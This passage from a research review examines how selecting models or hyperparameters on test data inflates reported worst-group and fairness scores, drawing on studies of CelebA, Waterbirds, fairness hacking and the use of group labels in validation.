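Lee and colleagues also retrained these methods and several others, using the same selection rule on validation data for all of them. Results were mixed for the methods whose selection rules had been unspecified. On BFFHQ, where the task is to tell young faces from old ones and gender is the misleading clue, DisEnt scored 71.7% and ordinary training 73.5% when 0.5% of training images broke the pattern. The DisEnt paper had also used this setting, with the same type of network. On Colored MNIST, a dataset of coloured digits, LfF kept its advantage over ordinary training, scoring 86.4% against 81.6% when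 5% of the images broke the pattern.

So a missing rule doesn't mean that a method fails. DisEnt's poor result also doesn't show that anyone had used the test set for selection, because Lee and colleagues did not repeat the runs with test-set selection to see whether DisEnt's advantage came back.

### Examples from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still select on test data. Franks and Miroshnikov (2025) did so at several steps in *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics*. They developed ways to adjust a trained model so that its scores are distributed more evenly between groups, and tested them on Adult, a bank marketing dataset, and COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. They split each dataset in half and had no separate validation set.

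| Step | Data used |
|---|---|
| Deciding when to stop training the base model | Test half |
| Choosing the base model from 100 random configurations | Test half |
| Fitting the adjustments that reduce bias | Training half |
| Choosing which adjusted models to plot | Test half |
| Reporting the results | Test half |

Franks and Miroshnikov trained their base models with CatBoost, a library that combines many small decision trees. They picked the model with the lowest test loss among those whose training and test losses differed by less than 10%. If no model met that condition, they took the one with the smallest difference. Selecting on test loss made the base model look better than it was, but did not obviously favour any one adjustment method, because every method started from the same base model and fairness played no part in the selection.

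The choice of which adjusted models to plot is more concerning. Each method produced many models with different balances between loss and bias, and the researchers kept those with the best trade-offs on the test half. One method had more than 2,000 candidates and some had about 400, while a method called optimal transport projection had 15. Even so, optimal transport projection did best on the bank data and was among the two best on Adult, so a larger number of candidates can't explain its success. However, its training used the test half to decide when to stop, which gave it a different advantage.

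The test halves were fairly large, with about 24,000 people for Adult, 21,000 for the bank data and 3,000 for COMPAS, so the inflation of overall scores was probably small. The effect may have been larger for bias on the bank data, where only about 1,100 people in the test half belonged to the protected age group. After one method did badly on the bank data, Franks and Miroshnikov also changed its loss function and reported better results on the same dataset. Dwork and colleagues warned about this kind of adaptive reuse. Franks and Miroshnikov report all these details, mostly in appendices, but don't describe them as a limitation.

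Another example uses a measure closer to worst-group accuracy. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses image-editing models to create training pictures that break a spurious pattern, for example by turning a young woman into a young man. The paper reports the checkpoint that did best on validation data. It also reports the one with the highest test accuracy on images that break the pattern, "following the evaluation protocol of prior works".

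That reason suggests that choosing checkpoints on the test set has become a convention in this line of research. A researcher who reports only the validation-selected score puts a new method at a disadvantage against older methods whose published scores are inflated. Seo and colleagues report both scores, so readers can compare their results with those in older papers and see how much choosing the checkpoint on the test set adds to the score.

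### Choosing the measurement instead of the model

None of these cases shows an intention to mislead. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) studies how someone could deliberately make an unfair model look fair, or a fair one look unfair. It doesn't discuss hyperparameters. The person keeps the same model and searches for a way to measure its fairness that gives the result they want.

One way to select on test data is to choose the attribute that defines the groups. Meding and Hagendorff simulated a classifier with 75% accuracy on 100 people and gave each person 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes. The classifier treated everyone alike, but some attributes still appeared to show a bias. If each attribute splits the people into two groups of 50, the accuracy gap between the groups has a standard error of about 8.7 points. The largest of 1,000 such gaps in a given direction would average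 about 28 points. The same calculation applies to picking the best of many model configurations.

They repeated the exercise with real data from an American survey of medical spending, using 134 yes-or-no attributes. For race, they compared ordinary 95% confidence intervals with wider ones that allow for 134 comparisons (the Bonferroni correction).

| Measure | Gap by race | Ordinary interval | Corrected interval |
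|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | −12.1 points | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 points | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Statistical parity | −8.4 points | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

After the correction, only the gap in statistical parity is still clearly different from zero. The paper's text gives error rate as the exception, but this doesn't match its numbers. The correction protects against false alarms, but a company could also use it to hide a real problem in its model by testing a hundred irrelevant attributes alongside race, so that the corrected interval widens enough to include zero. Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing the attributes before looking at the data, which would also prevent this.

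The other way is to choose the fairness measure. On the same survey data, four of 12 measures indicated bias against white people and eight indicated bias against black people. The measures define fairness differently, so a larger sample would not settle the disagreement. In a simulation where the classifier was far more accurate for one group than for the other, three of the 12 measures still showed no bias.

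When a benchmark fixes worst-group accuracy as its score, researchers can't choose the measure that favors their method, but they can still choose groups that do. On CelebA, a researcher who decides between two groups and four after seeing the results can change the published score far more than any search over random seeds would.

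## How large is the inflation when it is measured?

Fregonara and colleagues found that choosing among 30 configurations on the test set raised a model's published average accuracy by 0.1 to 2.8 points, and generally by more when the test set was small. No study appears to have isolated the same effect for worst-group accuracy. The evidence for that measure consists of extrapolation, one benchmark that used two selection rules, and several experiments with other fairness scores.

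### Two selection rules on the same trained models

Fregonara and colleagues tested eight network architectures on each of five classification benchmarks. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs, and MNIST-1D consists of short synthetic signals modelled on handwritten digits. The other three are language tasks: RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical).

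For each run, the researchers randomly drew a new training set from the whole pool with replacement and split the remaining examples, about 37% of the pool, evenly into a validation set and a test set. They then trained 30 randomly chosen configurations, scored each on both sets, and recorded which scored best on each set. They did 30 runs per architecture, training 7,200 models per benchmark and 36,000 in all.

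Their measure of inflation is the gap

$$\Delta = A(\lambda_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{test}}) - A(\lambda_{\text{val}}, D_{\text{test}}),$$

where $A(\lambda, D)$ is the accuracy of configuration $\lambda$ on dataset $D$, and $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{val}}$ are the configurations that scored best on the test and validation sets. Both terms are test scores from the same 30 trained models, so only the selection rule differs. The gap can't be negative, because no configuration beats $\lambda_{\text{test}}$ on the test set.

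Optimistic bias is the difference between a winner's score and its true accuracy, whereas the gap is the difference between that score and the score of a model chosen on validation data. The two should agree on average in this design because the validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same pool, so neither selection rule should find models with higher true accuracy than the other.

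A further check on CIFAR-10 supports this. The researchers rescored the chosen models on CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of 2,000 similar images. Models chosen on validation data averaged 86.16% accuracy and those chosen on test data averaged 86.12%, so test-set selection no longer gave an advantage.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Gap across architectures (points) | Average gap | Standard error | Average gap in standard errors |
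|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| MRPC | 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.28 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.13 | 1.80 | 0.63 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.80 | 2.07 | 0.87 |

The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracies and test-set sizes. If all 30 configurations had been equally good and their errors independent, the average gap would have been about 2.04 standard errors. The measured gaps are a quarter to a half of that, so correlated errors and real differences between configurations reduce the bias but leave a substantial part of it.

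Even a short search can produce a gap. On four of the benchmarks, test-set selection needed only three configurations to reliably beat validation selection, and on CIFAR-10 it needed about 15. Still, selecting a model on the test set inflates results far less than training on it. Networks trained directly on the test examples scored between 98.9% and 100%, and test-set selection covered less than a tenth of the distance to those scores.

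Fregonara and colleagues also compared the gap with how much a validation-selected score varies when the whole procedure is rerun with new data splits, configurations and seeds. The average gap was smaller than one standard deviation of this variation in 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. Four of the five exceptions were on MRPC. The largest gap relative to this variation was 1.25 standard deviations, for DistilBERT, a small language model, on RTE.

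They conclude that the inflation is no worse than the noise already present in benchmark results. That is a fair description of any single run, but averaging over repeated runs reduces only the noise, which goes in both directions, because the inflation always favours the method. On RTE, averaging 30 runs shrinks a typical standard deviation of 2.3 points to a standard error of about 0.4, but leaves the average gap at 1.8.

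### What the gaps imply for a small group

The smallest test sets in this experiment had about 509 examples. The worst group on Waterbirds is often waterbirds on land, which has 642 test images and so is within the range Fregonara and colleagues studied. CelebA has 180 test images of blond men, which is well below that range.

For whole test sets, the gap was between 0.53 and 0.95 standard errors. If the same range holds for a group with a true accuracy of 80%, selecting the best of 30 configurations on the test set would add 0.8 to 1.5 points when the group has 642 examples, 1.6 to 2.8 points when it has 180, and 2.1 to 3.8 points when it has 100.

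These inferences could be wrong in either direction. Configurations' predictions may differ more on a minority group than on the data as a whole, which would make the inflation larger, but their true accuracies may also differ more on that group, which would make it smaller.

Even the low end of this range could change how methods rank. In Yang and colleagues' main CelebA results, five of 17 methods have worst-group accuracies between 68.3% and 70.7%. If one of those five had used test-set selection and the others had not, an extra 1.6 to 2.8 points could have moved it past most or all of the other four.

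Some benchmark groups are smaller still. Yang and colleagues planned for 50 test examples in each group of NICO++, but three of their methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% with every random seed. Neither percentage is possible with 50 examples, so the groups that determined those scores must have been a different size, probably much smaller.

### Do rankings survive if everyone selects on the test set?

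Fregonara and colleagues argue that consistent test-set selection may do little harm to a comparison, because it raises all the scores together. This holds as long as the real differences between configurations are larger than the differences due to chance on a particular dataset.

Fregonara and colleagues have a practical reason for making the argument, which is that published results already contain test-set selection. For instance, an official PyTorch training example keeps whichever checkpoint scores best on the ImageNet data that researchers commonly use for their final results. A newcomer who selects on validation data is at a disadvantage against such results. Fregonara and colleagues suggest that researchers could also select on the test set, say so, and compare only with others who did the same. They say they don't want to make the practice normal.

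Their results support the argument for average accuracy. When only one model used test-set selection, 18 of the 40 models overtook a rival, but only two did when all of them used it. In those two cases, the models' average scores differed by 0.30 points on MRPC and 0.14 on CoLA, far less than the variation between runs.

These rankings average 30 runs, whereas most papers have only one test set. Within a single run, selecting every model on the test set reversed an average of 1.0 (CIFAR-10) to 3.6 (MRPC) of the 28 pairs formed by the eight models. Repeating the experiment with validation selection reversed more pairs, from 2.5 on CIFAR-10 to 7.2 on MRPC, so test-set selection changed the order less than a new data split did. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence here, because those models differ so much in accuracy that tuning could hardly reorder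 them.

But the inflation varied across models. On RTE, the most accurate model, RoBERTa-base, gained 1.26 points from test-set selection, while the least accurate, DistilBERT, gained 2.81. Their ranking stayed the same only because they were more than 14 points apart. With the same difference in gains, a method up to 1.5 points weaker than another would have ranked above it. On four of the five benchmarks, weaker models tended to gain more than stronger ones.

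Inflation is probably more unequal across methods in fairness research than in the benchmark of Fregonara and colleagues, which gave all eight models the same hyperparameters, the same ranges and exactly 30 tries, although this too is an inference. Fairness methods usually add their own hyperparameters. In the image experiments of Yang and colleagues, ERM had two hyperparameters to tune, group DRO three, and Just Train Twice four.

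Extra hyperparameters don't necessarily increase the bias if every method gets the same number of tries, as in that benchmark. But a researcher who tries five values of each hyperparameter would train 25 versions of ERM and 625 of Just Train Twice. The factor $c(T)$ in the bias formula would be 1.97 for ERM and about 3.10 for Just Train Twice, so the inflation would be nearly 60% larger for Just Train Twice if nothing else differed.

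Methods also differ in how much their scores depend on tuning. Idrissi and colleagues compared each method's five best configurations and found that worst-group test accuracy varied less among them for methods that use group labels. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022) compared methods on tabular data about people and communities. It found that XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was much less sensitive to its hyperparameters than group DRO and a related method.

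Neither comparison shows which methods would gain more from test-set selection, because neither separates real differences between configurations, which reduce the bias, from chance differences, which increase it.

Treating the compared methods unequally remains the greater danger. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Koleiev and colleagues in which a single model reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting drug properties after being deliberately tuned on test data.

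### The closest evidence on worst-group accuracy

Yang and colleagues come closest to measuring the inflation in worst-group accuracy, though that was not their aim. When group labels were available for both training and validation, they selected models by worst-group accuracy on the test set to find each method's best possible performance. When no group labels were available, they selected models by worst-class accuracy (the lowest accuracy on any one class) on validation data.

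ERM and Just Train Twice don't use group labels in training, so for them the main difference between the two settings is the selection rule. The table shows their worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text benchmarks.

| Benchmark | ERM, validation selection | ERM, test-set selection | Just Train Twice, validation selection | Just Train Twice, test-set selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
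| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 69.1% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 62.6% | 48.3% | 70.0% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 63.7% | 51.0% | 64.3% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 66.8% | 65.1% | 69.1% |

ERM beats Just Train Twice on three of the four benchmarks with validation selection but loses on all four with test-set selection. A reader who saw only the test-selected scores would conclude that Just Train Twice reliably improves on ERM.

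Some of this difference may be a real improvement in worst-group accuracy rather than inflation, because the test-set rule used group labels to choose a configuration and the validation rule did not. The 70.0% on CelebA also has a standard deviation of 10.2 points across three seeds.

Another of their findings suggests that group information explains most of the jump. Yang and colleagues report that having group labels in the training data did not benefit ERM or Just Train Twice. If they were comparing these test-selected scores with scores selected by worst-group accuracy on validation data, reusing the test set added little for these two methods on average.

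They also compared ways of deciding when to stop training. Across 12 datasets, stopping at the best worst-class validation accuracy gave an average worst-group test accuracy 2.4 points lower than choosing the stopping point on the test set. The difference was 0.8 points on Waterbirds, 5.0 on CelebA and 5.3 on NICO++. This difference again combines the effects of missing group labels and of reusing test data.

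Two of the 12 datasets largely avoid that problem. ImageNetBG puts objects on unusual backgrounds, and Living17 has 17 classes of living things. Neither has a group attribute, so the classes serve as the groups and the validation rule is missing no group information. The differences were 0.7 and 1.6 points. These are probably the cleanest published figures, although both datasets test models on kinds of images absent from training, which could add to the difference.

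*Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) varied each group's weight in the score used to choose a model, then measured accuracy on CelebA's blond men and on the other groups. The results show how much the choice of model depends on the group weighting, but not how much accuracy is inflated when researchers choose and report on the same examples.

### How chosen fairness scores hold up on new data

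Experiments with other fairness scores show the bias more directly. In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) proposed searching for hyperparameters that make a model both accurate and fair. They compared four fairness-aware searches with three standard ones based only on predictive performance. They selected a model from each search using validation data, then scored it on a separate test set.

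Their fairness score is the lowest error rate of any group divided by the highest, or the same ratio for true-positive rates, so 100% means the groups have equal rates. They used a private dataset of over 500,000 bank-account applications, where the task is to detect fraud, and three smaller public datasets. Donors Choose, the only one new to this report, concerns school projects at risk of not getting funded. The table shows the average fairness score for each kind of search.

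| Dataset | Fairness-aware, validation | Fairness-aware, test | Standard, validation | Standard, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts | 71.3% | 76.0% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Donors Choose | 97.3% | 82.7% | 26.9% | 33.6% |
| Adult | 87.6% | 84.9% | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| COMPAS | 87.6% | 77.0% | 44.0% | 47.1% |

If Cruz and colleagues had chosen hyperparameters and reported results on the same data, they would have published their validation figures, which are about 15, 3 and 11 points higher than the test results on the three public datasets. A harder test set can't easily explain these gaps, because the standard searches, which did not select for fairness, had slightly higher average fairness scores on test than on validation.

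Predictive performance also fell between validation and test when the search optimized only for that. These standard searches lost about 7 points of precision on Donors Choose and 4.5 on COMPAS, more than the fairness-aware searches did.

There was no fall on the bank data, which is at least ten times as large as the public datasets. Size doesn't fully explain the differences between datasets, because the fall was larger on Donors Choose than on the much smaller COMPAS. The Donors Choose task allowed only 1,000 positive predictions, which may have left few examples for comparing the groups.

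Most of the improvement was real despite the inflation. On Donors Choose, the fairness-aware searches scored 82.7% on test data, compared with 33.6% for the standard ones. A ratio between groups is noisier than the accuracy of a single group, so these falls can't be converted into points of worst-group accuracy.

Choosing by a noisy score can also produce a worse model. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a collection of image benchmarks, found that with many groups, tuning on the average accuracy of the three worst groups gave higher test worst-group accuracy than tuning on the single worst group. In one such setting, even tuning on ordinary accuracy worked slightly better.

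### Fairness scores that change with the data split

In *Debiasing classifiers*, Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues (2020) applied three bias-reduction methods in nine experiments, each with its own dataset, and repeated each experiment on 100 different train-test splits. They left every hyperparameter at its default, so their results show the noise that a search could exploit.

A method that made the classifier fairer on one split often made it less fair on another. In four of the nine experiments, no method reached the best possible fairness. The uncertainty in the fairness scores was usually about ten times the uncertainty in accuracy.

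Agrawal and colleagues also derived a formula for this uncertainty, in which part of the variance is inversely proportional to a group's share of the data. In a simulation with 20,000 examples, fairness scores did vary more when the protected group was rarer.

*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) shows how someone could exploit such unstable scores. The paper uses "d-hacking" (discrimination hacking) to mean selecting a model, deliberately or not, because it looks fair on a particular sample. The name comes from p-hacking, in which scientists reanalyse data until a result looks statistically significant.

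In one study, four types of classifier were trained to approve men and women at equal rates, and each was tested on ten random splits. On 2,754 mortgage applications from Boston, logistic regression was the least fair on average. Its approval rates for men and women differed by an average of 20.1 points, against 9.0 to 10.6 for the other three. But on its best split the difference was 6.7 points, the lowest of the four classifiers on that split. Someone who published only that split could present logistic regression as the fairest of the four.

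On German Credit, the difference for logistic regression averaged 9.2 points but was only 0.8 on its best split. Chance alone could produce a difference that small. Each test set had 200 people. If half were women and a model truly approved 70% of each sex, the smallest of ten measured differences would average about 0.7 points. The four classifiers' averages ranged only from 8.1 to 9.2 points, so these data are weak evidence that logistic regression was the least fair. Neural networks were just as unstable. One averaged 10.8 points on the mortgage data but 0.7 on its best split.

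Black and colleagues selected a favourable split rather than hyperparameters, so this isn't strictly test-set selection. But the bias arises in the same way, because in both cases the reported score is the best of several noisy ones.

The problem also matters outside research. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* explains that US law can make a firm liable if it fails to adopt an equally effective policy that does less harm to protected groups, which gives firms a reason to search through many models. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) shows that on a fixed set of people, a search can almost always find such an alternative in hindsight. It is harder to show that the alternative will also be fairer to people outside that set.

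## Is it legitimate to choose by worst-group accuracy on a validation set?

Choosing a configuration on separate validation data keeps the luck of the search out of the published score, however many configurations the researcher tries.

Computing worst-group accuracy on validation data requires a group label for every validation example, but many fairness methods are meant for people who have no such labels. Just Train Twice, for example, uses none in training. If researchers tune it with group labels, the published score is an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen model works, but someone without labels would probably have chosen a worse model.

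### How much the labels help

Idrissi and colleagues measured the value of these labels by selecting from the same trained models with and without them. They used Waterbirds, CelebA and two text benchmarks, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are a misleading sign of toxicity.

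The researchers compared ERM, Just Train Twice and group DRO with four simple ways of balancing the training data. These balanced either classes or groups, by discarding examples (subsampling) or drawing evenly (resampling). The researchers tried 50 random hyperparameter configurations per method on each benchmark and ran each configuration five times, for a total of 7,000 runs. For the main results, they selected hyperparameters by worst-group validation accuracy. They also repeated the selection using average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels.

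| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Points lost without validation group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 19.7 |
| Class resampling | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 24.4 |
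| Group resampling | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 14.9 |

Group labels helped more in selection than in training. When both methods used validation labels for selection, group DRO beat ERM by 7 points. Validation labels improved ERM by 15.6 points, to an average of 73.5%. The best method with group labels in training but not in selection was group subsampling, which averaged 68.4%.

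Removing the validation labels also changes the ranking of the methods. Just Train Twice is slightly ahead of ERM in the table, but without those labels it falls to 54.4%, behind ERM's 57.9%, so its intended users would have done better with ERM.

Simple balancing did almost as well as the more elaborate methods. Class resampling beat Just Train Twice by 2.1 points on average, and group subsampling came within 1.7 points of group DRO. Group DRO leads only because of MultiNLI. On the other three benchmarks, group subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that too few MultiNLI examples contain negation words for a step as drastic as balancing to be worthwhile.

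Group subsampling also depended least on careful selection. When the researchers allowed no early stopping and only weak weight decay, group subsampling lost 1.5 points, while the other methods lost between 6.5 and 12. It took about 5 minutes per epoch, compared with 39 for group DRO.

The same experiment gives a rough idea of how much test-set selection would have added. Idrissi and colleagues list the range of test scores among each method's five best configurations on each benchmark. In 18 of the 28 cases, the configuration they chose on validation data has the top score in that range, and in the other ten the top score is 0.1 to 1.1 points higher. These scores are averages over five runs, so someone who picked the best single run on the test set would gain more. Even so, the gain from test-set selection looks small beside the 10 to 24 points that depend on group labels.

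### Changing the mix of groups

Average accuracy is a poor selection rule here because it gives rare groups so little weight. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, a later version of *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?*, varied that weight step by step. They chose models by

$$\text{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\text{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}},$$

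where $p_g$ is the share of the data in group $g$ and $\text{Acc}_g$ is the accuracy on that group. With $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary average accuracy, and with $\alpha = 0$ every group counts equally. Negative values favour rare groups, and values above 1 favour common ones even more than the data do. On CelebA, the choice of $\alpha$ changes the weight on blond men enormously.

| $\alpha$ | Weight on blond men |
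|---|---|
| −1 | 91% |
| −0.5 | 65% |
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0.02% |

For each method, Shrestha and colleagues trained nine models with different learning rates and weight decays, then selected one with each of seven values of $\alpha$. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men generally varied a lot with $\alpha$, and accuracy on the other groups varied less. The variation was largest for group DRO, group upweighting (which gives examples from rare groups more influence on the loss) and RUBi (which gives more influence to examples that a model of the spurious clue gets wrong). When the researchers selected with equal group weights, these three methods raised accuracy on blond men from 42.8% under ordinary training to between 68.9% and 80.0%. So a user who tunes them on the wrong mix of groups may lose much of the benefit. Accuracy hardly varied for two other methods, but they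 were no better than ordinary training.

The selection rule can strongly affect which groups a method works well for. LfF, for example, trains a deliberately biased model and then concentrates on the examples that are hard for that model. With the default value of LfF's main setting, Shrestha and colleagues got 86% accuracy on blond men but low accuracy on everyone else. With the value that did best when all groups counted equally, accuracy on blond men was 46.1%.

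Shrestha and colleagues object to tuning on data with the same mix of groups as the test set, because developers often don't know what the mix will be when the model is used. This objection doesn't fully apply to worst-group accuracy, which doesn't depend on the mix. For example, doubling the number of dark-haired women in the validation set leaves the accuracy on blond men unchanged. But the researcher still has to know which groups matter, which can be just as hard as knowing the mix.

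### Selecting by the worst class

A researcher without group labels can still use class labels to select the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Yang and colleagues compared rules for deciding when to stop training, and this one did best on average. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost relative to the best stopping point on the test set, both averaged over six datasets and separately for two of them, CelebA and CheXpert (chest X-rays).

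| Score used to stop training | Six datasets | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Balanced accuracy (the mean over classes) | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| AUROC (how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones) | 8.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 |

Selecting by worst-class accuracy avoided most of the loss from selecting by overall accuracy, without extra labelling. But the results varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points on CelebA.

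Of the 3,056 blond people in CelebA's validation set, 182 are men, so a 10-point rise in accuracy on those men raises accuracy on the blond class by 0.6 points and overall accuracy by 0.09. Worst-class accuracy is still a weak signal about blond men. Choosing by worst-class accuracy works mainly because a model that predicts "blond" too rarely also does badly on blond women. It would probably miss a model that did badly on one group but well on the rest of that group's class.

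Waterbirds is a special case because its validation set contains group information even when nobody uses the group labels. Each kind of bird is split evenly between land and water backgrounds in that set, so accuracy on waterbirds is the average of their accuracy on the two backgrounds. Failure on the rare group therefore greatly lowers the class's accuracy. This may be why stopping by worst-class accuracy lost only 0.8 points on Waterbirds.

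Results for last-layer retraining (DFR) support the same conclusion. When Yang and colleagues had no group labels, their group-based methods treated classes as groups, and DFR scored 89.0% on Waterbirds and 73.7% on CelebA. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reproduces figures from the same benchmark in which DFR scored 91.0% and 90.4% with group labels. Removing the labels therefore lowered the score by 2 points on Waterbirds and nearly 17 on CelebA. The drop on Waterbirds was probably small because balancing the two classes in its validation set automatically balances all four groups. A good result on Waterbirds "without group labels" is thus weak evidence that a method would work on data that nobody has balanced.

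### Group labels in papers that train without them

Recent papers still train without group labels but use them to select models. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains its network without group labels. It splits the training examples in half by how much more closely they resemble their own class than the other, then learns features that work on both halves. It saves several checkpoints, fits a new last layer to each on group-labelled validation data, and keeps the combination with the highest worst-group accuracy on that data.

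True group labels therefore help track checkpoints, fit the last layer, set its penalty and choose the final model. Wang and colleagues report in their results table whether each method uses group labels in training, and whether it uses validation labels for selection only, for fitting as well, or not at all. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, earlier methods that use validation labels only for selection average between 76.3% and 82.1%, while those that also fit part of the model on them average between 80.9% and 83.9%. ProME averages 87.0%.

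The older methods' scores come from papers with different tuning procedures, as Wang and colleagues point out, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. In the table, ERM without group labels averages 59.1%. When Idrissi and colleagues searched hyperparameters widely and used group labels for selection, ERM averaged 75.5% on the same three benchmarks.

ProME's experiments suggest that much of its worst-group accuracy comes from the validation labels, at least on Waterbirds. Wang and colleagues trained four variants of the label-free stage. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.0% to 81.2% before they fitted the new last layer, and from 90.3% to 91.6% afterwards. By then, a variant without the penalty that makes features work on both halves did as well as the one with it.

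When they fitted the last layer on group-balanced training data instead, accuracy on Waterbirds was 73.8%, compared with 92.5% when they used validation data. On CelebA the difference was less than 2 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the smallest group. In Waterbirds that group is waterbirds on land, with 56 images in the training set and 133 in the validation set. The network had also been trained on the training images, which may have made them less useful for correcting its mistakes.

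ProME fits each last layer on the whole validation set and then ranks the layers on the same examples to choose one. This may favour a layer that merely fits those examples well, which could lead to a worse choice, but it doesn't inflate the test score.

Park and colleagues select every method by worst-group accuracy, so that all of them benefit from the same information. Their own method, SCER, adds a penalty to group DRO that discourages the classifier from relying on features that differ between backgrounds. SCER uses group labels in training in its main experiments, while several of its competitors, including ERM and Just Train Twice, use none in training.

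Choosing by worst-group accuracy on a validation set is a fair way to find the best training method for someone who has group labels, but it can't establish which is best for someone who has none, as the reversal between ERM and Just Train Twice shows. Park and colleagues do separate methods by their use of group labels. Their main text covers ERM and the methods that use group labels throughout, and an appendix covers the rest.

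Another complication is that Park and colleagues took many of their baseline scores from earlier papers, including that of Yang and colleagues, instead of rerunning the methods. Each copied score reflects the selection rule used in the earlier paper, so the methods share a rule only if the earlier papers used the same one.

### When the groups are unknown or only partly known

Researchers can label only the groups they have thought of, however large their labelling budget. Shrestha and colleagues demonstrated this using Biased MNIST, a dataset of digits with seven misleading clues, including the colour of the digit and the shapes around it. For each clue, they measured how much accuracy fell when the clue pointed to the wrong digit. Under ordinary training, the fall was 30.0 points for surrounding shapes and 35.9 for digit colour. When they trained with group upweighting, using labels for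 the shapes, the fall for shapes shrank to 4.4 points, but the fall for digit colour grew to 38.2 and overall accuracy dropped from 42.0% to 21.5%.

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, propose evaluating methods at three levels of knowledge about the groups. With complete knowledge, researchers select by worst-group accuracy over all groups. With partial knowledge, they select by worst-group accuracy over the groups they know, but test on all groups. With no knowledge, they select by worst-class accuracy, as Yang and colleagues did. Much real work is closest to the partial setting. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the patient groups that mattered changed with new variants and vaccination.

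They also prove that some group is always risky to omit. If researchers apply group DRO to the remaining groups, either ERM was already optimal for those groups, or some optimal solution has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group. With two groups, A and B, this follows because ERM has the lowest possible average loss, so any model with a lower loss on A must have a higher loss on B. The same reasoning applies to selection. If a researcher rejects the configuration with the best average accuracy because another does better on A, the replacement must do worse on B. This can be worthwhile if A was badly served, but it increases the harm if B was the worse-served group and nobody had labelled it.

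Gourabathina and colleagues' own method, MARLA, finds the directions in an ERM model's internal representation along which its errors concentrate, then adds a small correction to the model's outputs along those directions. With no group knowledge, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. It beat ERM by 0.9 points on records of heart patients and by 6.1 on intensive-care records. Several methods, including Just Train Twice, fell well below ERM on the heart data. Gourabathina and colleagues report that MARLA also improves worst-group accuracy when some or all groups are known.

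Another option is to estimate the groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) does this for models that have learned from many tables how to make predictions on a new one. In a simulation where two large groups made up 90% of the training data, one such model averaged about 66% across groups but only about 31% on the worst group.

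Kim and colleagues' method, DR-TFM, clusters the training examples within each class by the model's internal representations and treats each cluster as a group. One version applies group DRO to these clusters and adjusts only 0.016% of the model's parameters. They use no true group labels for training or selection. Across five benchmarks, DR-TFM had a higher average worst-group accuracy than the unadapted model and the other methods that use no true group labels.

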